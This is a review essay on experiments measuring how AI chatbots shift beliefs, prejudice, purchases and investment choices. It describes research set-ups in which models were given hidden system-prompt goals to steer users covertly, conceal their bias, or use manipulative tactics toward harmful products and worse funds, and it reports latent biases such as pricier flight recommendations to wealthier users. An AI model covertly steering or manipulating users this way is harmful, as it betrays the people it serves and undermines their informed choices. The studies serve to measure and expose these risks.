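Facts did little to improve British views of refugees, but they did more against a narrower target, belief in specific antisemitic conspiracy theories. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Participants explained their belief in their own words. Some then talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk the belief, while others talked to Claude about working from home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

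The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. Participants who got the warning could tell which answer the researchers would prefer, but were given no reason to change their minds. If people were only trying to please the researchers, the warning should have worked about as well as the conversation.

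Yet average favourability toward Jews did not clearly change, rising by 0.95 points with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5. Among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable, it rose by 7.3 points. The rest had less room to improve, and people can believe a story about a few powerful families without disliking Jews in general. About five weeks later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot still believed their conspiracy theory less than the control group did. But among those who had started out unfavourable, favourability no longer clearly differed between the groups in a direct comparison. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study, according to ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025).

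In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues tried to imitate deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, non-judgemental conversations with voters. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to about six exchanges with GPT-4o on transgender rights or to no conversation. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and GPT-4o adapted its arguments to the answers. It might stress equal treatment to someone who cared about fairness, or the views of medical organisations to someone who respected authority. The conversations raised support for transgender rights by between 0.09 and 0.29 SD, depending on the measure and the statistical method.

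Two features of the study complicate this result. Of the people assigned to the chatbot, 12.2% dropped out before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who disliked the chatbot's message were the most likely to leave, the remaining group would look more sympathetic even if nobody had changed their mind. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and still found effects, but no adjustment can account for everything that makes people quit. The chatbot also had instructions to suggest taking action, and the largest effect was on whether people said they would act, for example by signing a petition. Some may only have repeated what they had just agreed to in the chat.

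The follow-up a week later reached 1,155 people. Crabtree and colleagues write that the gains diminished, and overall they did, but not on every measure. With the most thorough adjustment, the effect on intentions fell from 0.23 to 0.04 SD, and the effect on warmth toward transgender people fell from 3.9 to 1.7 points out of 100. The effect on agreement with statements about equal rights stayed at 0.09 SD. None of these effects was statistically clear after a week, but for agreement with equal rights this is because the sample had shrunk.

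In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) ran an experiment on whether GPT-4o could change whom people see as "us" and whom as "them". They analysed the answers of 658 white Americans with no Latin American background, who had each exchanged five rounds of messages with the model. Depending on the version, the model presented Latin American immigrants as fellow members of a single American society, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate. The control group discussed technology in daily life.

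Both inclusive versions made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and more willing to say that they would act on immigrants' behalf. Neither had a clear direct effect on the belief that diversity is good for society, or on the only behaviour measured, an almost effortless email sign-up for information about organisations that help immigrants.

In most of these experiments, participants' answers changed most on the questions most closely related to the conversation. Imagining a refugee's hardship raised compassion more than it changed views on asylum numbers, and rebutting a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it more than it raised liking for Jews. Perhaps people learn what the conversation covers but do not generalise from it, or perhaps its content is still fresh in their minds.

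### Hidden slants and hostile ones

The experiment by Jeboda and colleagues is unusual in two respects. They hid the aim by telling participants that the study was about how people interact with chatbots on randomly chosen topics, and by putting the persuasive instructions in a system prompt. They also included the version that stressed separateness to test whether a chatbot could make divisions worse. The slant still wasn't subtle, since the chatbot argued its case in five replies of about 150 words each.

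Jeboda and colleagues predicted that this version would strengthen the sense of separateness and reduce willingness to help. In their abstract, they report shifts for both inclusive versions and none for the divisive one. They also found that participants whose wording grew closer to the chatbot's language of separateness were less willing to act for immigrants. But this is a correlation, and people who already saw immigrants as outsiders would have found that language easier to adopt.

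Another hidden slant had no detectable effect on how far people came to believe true political statements and reject false ones. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,711 people in the UK, who used GPT-4o to research political topics. Immigration was one of four possible topics. Some participants had the ordinary model, while others had a version instructed to argue persuasively for one side, chosen at random, or to back whatever the participant already believed. The result is better evidence that the instructions didn't harm people's knowledge than that they didn't move people towards one side, because half of the persuasive versions argued for each side and opposite shifts could have cancelled out in the average.

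Larger studies of persuasion on immigration have mostly had chatbots argue in favor of immigrants. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an experiment with 5,198 people, the chatbot gave only pro-immigration arguments. All four models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also argued only for the immigrants' side, on whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents. Rabb and colleagues cite a small British experiment from 2019 on hostility toward a minority, which did not involve a chatbot. Prejudice against Jews increased among 57 people exposed to the story that Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11.

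There are good ethical reasons for this gap. An experiment that makes people more hostile to refugees also harms refugees, who never agreed to take part. A covert slant also requires deceiving the participants. Ethics boards generally accept deception only if the researchers reveal it afterwards, and a follow-up after two weeks would mean leaving the hostile message uncorrected until then.

A correction can work well when it addresses a specific false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories and then rebut their own false claims. Afterwards, participants believed the theories less than they had at the start. A slant made up of true but one-sided facts would be harder to correct, because there is no false claim to withdraw.

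### Is hostility as easy to induce as sympathy?

The argument for equal effects is that a chatbot persuades the same way in both directions, by selecting facts, answering objections and sounding informed. Costello and colleagues provide the best direct comparison, although they studied conspiracy theories, not outgroups. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place was about as persuasive in both directions.

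The averages don't show that large shifts were more often toward disbelief. While 16% of participants moved 40 points or more toward rejecting a theory, only 7% moved that far toward believing one. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. This instruction favored disbelief because nearly all the theories were false, which left the model few accurate arguments for them.

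That advantage may not carry over to refugees. One assistant could start every answer about asylum with real crimes that refugees have committed, and another could start with refugees who became nurses. Requiring accuracy would do little to constrain either.

Hostile and friendly chatbots may also differ in how much they change views. Most people in the antisemitism study already viewed Jews favourably, so a hostile chatbot would have had more room to lower their ratings than a friendly one had to raise them. Psychologists have often found that negative information affects opinions of people more than positive information does. On the other hand, many people have heard hostile claims about immigrants for years, so a chatbot that repeats them adds little. This might explain why the divisive version in the experiment by Jeboda and colleagues seems to have had so little effect.

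Surveys may also measure shifts toward sympathy and hostility differently. People who have become a little more hostile to refugees may hesitate to tell a researcher, while people who have become no more sympathetic may still say they have. Both tendencies would make sympathy look easier to induce, relative to hostility, than it is. On present evidence, a hostile slant could plausibly have about as large an effect as a sympathetic one on similar questions. But the 9.7-point effect of the refugee roleplay doesn't establish that a hostile version would have an equal effect in the opposite direction.

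### What deployed assistants write about groups

Some products already show a latent slant against particular groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, report that when they searched Google for "I'm alone with an African", the AI summary above the results told them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A search about being alone with an Indian produced similar advice. A few days later, the French outlet Next ran similar tests on other assistants. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reported racist biases in answers about Algerians and Roma from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

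Reporters choose searches that are likely to produce something shocking, so these cases show that such answers occur but not how often. *StereoTales* (2026) is more systematic. It had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages and looked for traits that the models linked to particular groups more often than chance would explain. It found 1,580 such associations, and people rated how harmful each one was. Every model produced harmful ones, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that researchers in Israel found that popular chatbots tend to portray Jewish people as more privileged and dominant but less warm.

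All of this measures what assistants write, not how it affects the people who read it. The raters in *StereoTales* judged whether an association was harmful, but nobody tested whether reading the stories changed their view of anyone. A reader might not notice a stereotype in a story, might take it as confirmation of what they already thought, or might be annoyed enough to reject it. Few ordinary conversations are about immigrants, but a story or a job reference can contain a stereotype even when nobody raises the subject.

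Researchers could measure the effect on readers as Shu and colleagues did for history, by giving some people a model's default text and others a version without the stereotypes. This experiment would be easier than usual to justify ethically, because the people shown stereotypes would read only what the assistant already gives its users.

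## Can an assistant make people spend more or buy what it promotes?

An operator might profit directly from slanted advice about mattresses, though not from a slant about refugees. If the user with the $1,200 tax refund was going to buy a mattress anyway, and the assistant talks them into a different brand at the same price, that brand gains a sale but the user spends no more. If they would otherwise have bought a cheaper mattress or kept the old one, the assistant has raised their spending. People call both effects steering, but experiments have found large effects on which product people choose and a small, less certain effect on how much they spend.

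### Spending a euro more on a T-shirt

The most direct test of spending is Zac and Gal's *The price of advice* (2025). They gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive item left them with less money. They randomly assigned participants to shop with ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

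People who used the chatbots spent more than people who used search. The difference was largest for the customised ChatGPT, at more than one euro on average, or roughly 7% of the budget. Zac and Gal compared the Amazon ratings of what people bought and found no meaningful differences between the groups. They conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality.

The ratings are weak evidence about quality. Shoppers judge a T-shirt partly by what they paid for it, so a nine-euro shirt and a thirteen-euro shirt may both earn 4.4 stars even if the more expensive one lasts longer. The ratings make it unlikely that the chatbots found people much more satisfying clothes for the extra euro, but a modest improvement in the fabric could easily have gone unnoticed.

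Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to which products people saw and how they were described. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots tended to suggest well-known brands, which can charge more because people recognise them. In simulations with many automated queries, a few established brands took most of the top places. The customised ChatGPT also used slightly warmer and more positive language. One participant who wanted a black T-shirt got the reply "why not invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer. Trust doesn't seem to explain the effect, since chatbot users reported less trust than search users and found the task harder.

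Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini leaned toward brands without being instructed to, so this would be a latent slant. The customised version added an instructed slant. The one-euro figure compares that version with search, and ordinary chatbots also raised spending, so the instruction accounts for only part of the euro. Search is not a neutral baseline either, just as Wikipedia was not one for history. Listing best sellers first is also a slant, which in this case happened to favour cheaper goods.

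The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the four groups were equal, each had about 66 people. If individual spending typically varied by three euros, chance alone would often produce differences of half a euro between groups that size. The 15-euro limit may have reduced the effect, because the chatbot couldn't suggest anything more expensive. On the other hand, people may spend money a researcher has just given them more readily than their wages.

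Everyone in the experiment had to buy something, so it can't show whether an assistant leads people to buy things they would otherwise have skipped. It also followed a single purchase, so it can't show whether people's total spending changes. Someone who pays a euro more for a shirt on Monday may spend a euro less on Tuesday.

### Choosing between two novels

Researchers first tested product choice with a much simpler task. In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the UK choose between two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore* (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). Participants first spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about the books. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one novel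 subtly and not to lie.

One participant liked fantasy and crime novels, so the surreal *Kafka on the Shore* seemed a good match. But the assistant had instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It acknowledged the participant's taste, suggested that something realistic might be refreshing, and praised them for being open to new things. When another participant leaned toward *Norwegian Wood*, an assistant with the opposite instructions praised that book and then recommended *Kafka on the Shore*. A language model can find a reason to recommend almost any book to almost any reader, which makes it useful to sellers.

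Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants. This figure compares two slanted assistants, so it is larger than the effect of either one alone. Werner and colleagues did not test a neutral assistant, arguing that its result would fall between the other two. If it fell exactly halfway, each slanted assistant changed the choice of about 18% of participants.

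Participants said which book they would want to buy, but nobody bought one. The researchers had also told them that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so the slant was only partly hidden. Most participants recognised the steering when asked, and it still influenced them. The experiment showed that a chatbot could sway a choice between two similar products when the buyer had little at stake.

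### Choosing from thousands of books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to real shopping. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and let them choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers found out after collecting the data that they could not deliver eBooks, and paid each person who had kept a book its retail price instead.)

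Some participants typed queries into an ordinary search page. The others described what they liked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model searched the catalogue and showed the five best matches in a swipeable row. Software picked one of the five at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and their quality wouldn't explain higher sales. Someone choosing at random would pick the sponsored book 20% of the time.

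The groups differed in how the sponsored books were promoted:

- On the search page, they appeared at the top of the results.
- In the placement chat, they came first in the row, but the model used the catalogue's original descriptions for every book.
- In the persuasion chat, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose them.
- In the subtle chat, the model had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

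A fifth group had the persuasion chat with "Sponsored" labels and a warning, and chose sponsored books nearly as often as people who had the chat without the labels or warning.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 |
| Placement chat | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 |
| Persuasion chat | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 |

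Moving from search to chat made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade made a large difference. About one person in three chose a sponsored book who would have chosen something else in the placement chat. With the subtle chat, it was about one in seven. Hiding the aim therefore reduced the effect by more than half, although few people in either group noticed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues ran the subtle chat about two weeks after the others, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the earlier groups, but a 20-point gap is too large for that to explain.

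The five models did not clearly differ in how well they persuaded. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. They described nearly all sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, and often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. They gave the other books caveats or flat one-line descriptions. They rarely made outright false claims.

People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model had hedged about the alternatives or described them dully. Because the models chose these tactics during the conversations, the pattern doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice. An easily led reader might also prompt a model to use more of them. Still, the pattern fits the results of the subtle chat, where the models largely stopped describing rival books dully and hedged about them less, and the effect shrank.

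We can't assume the 61% figure holds for shopping in general. All five books matched the request, so most people probably had only a weak preference among them. The books were also free, and a bad choice would at worst have wasted an evening. Someone choosing a washing machine would have more reason to check the assistant's claims. But a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them, which Salvi and colleagues point out could make persuasion stronger than it was with randomly chosen books.

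### Would people give up a dollar for the book?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether the models had persuaded people to choose books they didn't really want. They offered every participant one dollar in place of the chosen book, since people who didn't want their book should readily take the money. They then told participants about the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. The second decision determined what people received.

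| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Placement chat | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion chat | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Subtle chat | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People in the persuasion chat were no more willing to give up their books than people who had used search. The difference was 4.6 points in the other direction (confidence interval −4.7 to 13.8), so the data rule out a large drop in how much people wanted their books. The groups were also about equally confident that their books suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models "generated genuine conviction".

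That seems too strong, because in every group most people took the dollar. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet almost everyone in a pilot took two dollars instead, so few participants can have felt strongly about their book. The test also detects only changes in value that cross one dollar. Someone persuaded to choose a book worth 20 cents to them over one worth 80 would have taken the dollar either way. The safer conclusion is that people wanted the promoted books about as much as they would have wanted the others.

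The dollar test is also this experiment's closest measure of spending, because people who kept the book gave up a dollar for it. Across the three groups in which a model used persuasion, including the one with labels, 38% kept the book, compared with 32% in the search and placement groups combined. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the groups were otherwise alike. However, the researchers did not plan this comparison, none of their planned comparisons was statistically clear, and two of the three persuasion groups took part later than the rest. Even at face value, the gap means that about six more people in every hundred gave up a dollar, or six cents per person on average. The same persuasion changed which book about a third of people chose.

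After the explanation, 26 people in the persuasion chat who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and 5 switched the other way. About 152 of the 404 people in this group had kept their book at first, so five in six of them stood by that choice. Some of them had chosen a book that nobody was promoting and had nothing to reconsider, so the share who switched may have been higher among people with a sponsored book. Participants may also have wanted to look consistent, since they had made the same decision a few minutes earlier. People who had already taken the dollar had no way to show regret about having been steered.

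In the search group, the explanation made almost no difference, although that page had also promoted sponsored books. There was a small but clear drop of 3.2 points even in the placement chat, where the model described every book neutrally. Perhaps people expect a shop to promote certain products but expect an assistant to act in their interest.

### Steering people toward harmful purchases

The books in these experiments were all reasonable choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied whether an assistant could lead people to products that were plainly bad for them. About half of their 233 participants considered purchases of a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop, while the rest dealt with emotional problems.

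Each case had four unbranded options and a scripted request in which an imaginary user stated a budget and some requirements. One option met the requirements. Another resembled a scam, with an attractive price, hardly any reviews and sales only by pre-order. The third had unnecessary features and cost more than the user's maximum. The fourth looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. With either of the last two, the buyer gets a different product and also pays more, so they combine the effects separated above.

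Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative version had a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for moving the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the best option. A third version had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

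With the manipulative version, people shifted to a harmful option in about six cases out of ten, compared with about three out of ten with the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues report rates of 62.3% and 35.8% in their abstract but 61.4% and 28.3% in their results section, so the manipulative instructions added between 26 and 33 percentage points. The third version, which added a list of tactics, did not increase the rate of harmful shifts further (59.6%). People switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral version and in about 5% with the manipulative ones.

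People who talked to the neutral version, which was trying to help, still moved to a harmful option in about three cases out of ten, which is surprisingly high. Either GPT-4o gave some bad advice or the options were not as clearly good and bad as the researchers intended. For example, a subscription with a low starting price is the better deal for someone who expects to cancel it early. The difference between the versions is therefore better evidence than the 60% rate alone, but it comes from only about 40 people per version, each judging three cases.

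Participants in this experiment had nothing to lose, because they weren't buying a tracker and the budget belonged to an imaginary person. They also had little to go on apart from short descriptions and the assistant. A real buyer would see the seller's website, have to enter card details and perhaps talk to a spouse, and any of these could put them off the scam-like product. Asking for ratings both before and after the conversation may also have led participants to change their answers because they thought they were expected to. On the other hand, real shoppers are often tired, in a hurry or already keen to buy, so they may be less careful than this suggests. Still, a hypothetical choice mostly shows whether an assistant can make a bad product sound good, and is much weaker evidence of how many people would pay for one.

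### Dearer flights for wealthier travellers

In all these experiments on product choice, someone told the assistant what to promote. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias that nobody had asked for. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran about 325,000 tests on 13 models acting as personal agents, which can look things up and carry out tasks for a user. The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

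In the flight tests, Alex might say only that they had a meeting in Chicago. The agent could consult Alex's profile or emails. It then recommended five flights from a set of 200 flights from Denver priced from $91 to $883. The flights and prices stayed the same, so any difference between rich and poor users had to come from the agent's recommendations.

With access to the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. The gap was $177 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $107 for GPT-5 and $13 for the small GPT-5-nano. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, and tests on health insurance and graduate programmes gave broadly similar results. Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly closed the gap in flight prices, but hiding the user's job or neighbourhood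 generally did not. A smaller gap remained when agents had only the emails, so they could infer a user's wealth from messages unrelated to travel.

Compared with flights recommended without any personal information, those recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more and those recommended to poor users cost $51 less. Like sycophancy, fitting advice to each user is not in itself a slant, but here the effects did not cancel out. With equal numbers of wealthy and poor users, using personal information raised the average price of the recommended flights by about $17.

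A more expensive flight is not necessarily worse for the user. A wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such recommendations leave users worse off. The cases are clearer when Alex asked for the cheapest option. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then mostly complied, with gaps of about $20 between wealthy and poor users. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users for the same request. The models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price. Setting a maximum price in dollars worked better than asking for the "cheapest" option and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

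These tests measured only what agents recommend. No real traveller saw or bought the flights, and each test was a single request under neutral instructions. OpenAI has said that the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

How much of the gap a traveller would actually pay depends on how they respond to the list. Someone shown flights averaging $336 can reject them or look elsewhere, and the placement chat suggests that showing a product first does little by itself. A list that leaves out the cheap flights is harder to resist, because the traveller has to suspect that cheaper flights exist. If the traveller also lets the agent book the flight, its bias directly affects the price they pay, without the agent having to persuade them.

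## Can an assistant steer people into worse investments?

It is hard to prove that an assistant harms anyone by recommending a more expensive flight, because that flight may suit a wealthy traveller. Harm is easier to show with some investments. If two funds track the same stock market index and differ only in their fees, everyone who picks the more expensive one ends up with less money. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested such a choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their chatbot raised the share of people who picked the better fund by 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one.

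### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel and colleagues gave each investor 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors first decided how much, from 15 to 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

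Investors then chose between two providers whose funds both tracked this index. Provider A charged 2 units for each period's purchase and took 9% of the fund's final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3% of the final value.

This looks like a trade-off, because each provider is cheaper on one of the fees. But for almost any given amount, one provider leaves the investor with more money however the index moves. Economists call the other one dominated, meaning that it pays less in every state of the world. A fixed charge matters most for small purchases and a percentage matters most for large ones, so A is better for small amounts and B for large ones. To find the dividing line, let:

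- x be the amount the investor pays in each period;
- βA and βB be the charges per purchase;
- αA and αB be the shares of the final value that the providers take, written as decimals (9% is 0.09).

After the purchase charge, x − β goes into the fund. The index multiplies this by some growth factor, and the provider then takes its share, which leaves the investor with (x − β)(1 − α) times the growth factor. Both funds have the same growth factor, so it cancels out of the comparison. This also holds for the sum of several periods' purchases. A is therefore better when

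(x − βA)(1 − αA) > (x − βB)(1 − αB).

If A takes the larger share at the end, multiplying out and collecting the terms in x gives

x < [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] / (αA − αB).

Suppose A charges 1 per purchase and 5% at the end, while B charges 4 and 2%. The threshold is (4 × 0.98 − 1 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02) = 2.97 / 0.03 = 99. The table checks this for a single period in which the index doesn't move.

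| Amount paid | Left with A | Left with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 × 0.95 = 46.55 | 46 × 0.98 = 45.08 |
| 99 | 98 × 0.95 = 93.10 | 95 × 0.98 = 93.10 |
| 200 | 199 × 0.95 = 189.05 | 196 × 0.98 = 192.08 |

If the index rose by 30%, every result in the table would rise by 30%, so the better provider would stay the same. With the fees in the experiment, the threshold was 66.7, so A was better for anyone who invested 66 units or less and B for everyone else.

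### What the chatbot changed

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had the investor's amount and both providers' fees. Greubel and colleagues randomly assigned which provider it promoted. In the system prompt, they told it to "subtly steer" undecided investors toward that provider and never to admit that it favoured one. They also told it to answer in at most three short sentences and to avoid calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one, although only a calculation could show which provider was better. When they asked the model neutrally for the better provider in 1,000 tests, it was right 99% of the time.

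Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who chose it after getting advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutrally presented | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

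Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of investors who chose correctly by 23.6 percentage points when it steered them toward the correct choice, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it steered them away. Reversing the direction of its steering thus changed the choice of about 53% of investors, compared with 36% for the choice between two Murakami novels.

"Neutral" refers only to how the researchers introduced this chatbot, since every version promoted one side. An unbiased assistant would presumably have recommended the better fund nearly every time, as GPT-5 mini did in the tests, and raised the share of correct choices to around 87%. A slant toward the worse fund therefore lowered that share by about 53 percentage points compared with an unbiased assistant, and by 29 points compared with no advice.

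Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another instead of randomly assigning investors to them, so the groups differ somewhat. For example, 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with about 30% of those with the neutrally presented chatbot. Adjusting for such differences hardly changes the estimates, which become 21.6 and 30.2 points. The 53-point gap doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned which fund the adviser promoted within each group.

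A bigger reservation is that choosing the worse fund cost very little. At the index's average growth, an investor who put in all 100 units lost less than six pence by doing so, and nobody could expect to lose more than about nine pence. Trusting a chatbot may be sensible when checking would save only a few pence. Real fees can cost far more because they compound. £10,000 growing at 4.8% a year after fees becomes about £40,800 in 30 years, but at 4.3% it becomes about £35,400. A real investor therefore has much more reason to check, though half a percentage point a year may not look worth the trouble.

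### Investors who would have chosen well

Greubel and colleagues also separately analyzed the 1,203 investors who put in at least 67 units, for whom B was better. These large investors were less risk-averse and scored somewhat higher on financial literacy than the 897 small investors. Without advice, 87.7% of the large investors chose correctly, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse fund. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the experiment, concludes that AI can "persuade financially capable individuals to abandon choices they would otherwise have made correctly".

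Skill may not explain why these people had chosen correctly. Without advice, most small investors also chose B, although it was the worse fund for them. Greubel and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for the lower management fee, which resembles the main fee that real funds advertise. This rule of thumb favours B whatever the amount invested, so large investors who used it would seem more capable than small investors who did the same. The next table therefore shows how many people chose A, whether or not it was the right choice for them.

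| Investors | No advice | Neutrally presented chatbot promoted A | Neutrally presented chatbot promoted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investors, for whom A was better | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% |
| Large investors, for whom B was better | 12.3% | 51.6% | 5.0% |

When the chatbot promoted fund A, the share of investors choosing it rose by 46 percentage points among small investors, who gained from the switch, and by 39 points among large investors, who lost from it. Whether the fund suited them seems to have made little difference to how many people switched. Many of the large investors probably gave up a rule of thumb that happened to suit them. That is less alarming than giving up an informed judgement, but it cost them just as much.

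A four-question quiz measured financial knowledge more directly. Among people whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices was about five percentage points higher for each extra quiz question answered correctly, after adjusting for the amount invested and other characteristics. This suggests that knowledge offers some protection, but not much. The quiz was easy, with an average score of 3.5 out of 4, so it could hardly distinguish experts from people who understood the basics well.

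Investors were also fairly satisfied with bad advice. They rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot's advice at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

### Competition from paid advisers

The lay advisers were other participants, who chatted with investors by text and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were randomly assigned to promote. An adviser had roughly thirty times as much to gain as any investor could expect to lose. Even so, lay advisers influenced people less than the chatbots did. They raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points when promoting the better fund and lowered it by 15 when promoting the worse one.

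The bank's chatbot allows the fairest comparison with lay advisers, because investors in both groups knew that another participant's bonus depended on their choice. This disclosure did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. Investors using the chatbot chose correctly 9.9 points more often than those with lay advisers when it promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one.

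Professionals came closer to matching the chatbots. Greubel and colleagues recruited 200 people who gave their job as financial adviser and paired each with one investor. When the advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots' 6-point advantage in promoting the better fund is of borderline statistical significance. The experiment can't establish that chatbots persuade better than professionals, who normally know their clients and talk to them for longer than a few text messages.

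Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the chatbots' advantage. Conversation length did not explain it, since most investors sent a single message to either kind of adviser. The chatbots used fees as an argument in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%. Clear recommendations were associated with a success rate about 35 percentage points higher. Appeals to risk were associated with a rate 11 points lower, perhaps because both funds carried the same market risk. But neither the types of argument nor measures of style, such as how analytical or positive the language was, explained the chatbots' advantage.

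They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for this rating reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the advantage was 6.3 points after also adjusting for style. GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own writing and may favour it, but a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. The analysis explains little, because a high rating doesn't show what made the advice persuasive. Investors also knew whether their adviser was an AI, and they may have trusted an AI more with arithmetic.

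### A stable fund or a risky one

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues includes a larger set of finance experiments, with 3,309 of the study's 10,101 participants. The researchers told people in the UK, the US and India that they were testing an investment platform. Participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two invented funds to make the most profit over five years. In the British and American versions, one fund held the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one. The other held young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.

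Most participants then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one of the funds. In non-explicit steering, the model had this goal and instructions not to invent information or deceive. In explicit steering, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The control group instead turned over six cards with short arguments in the style of market analysts.

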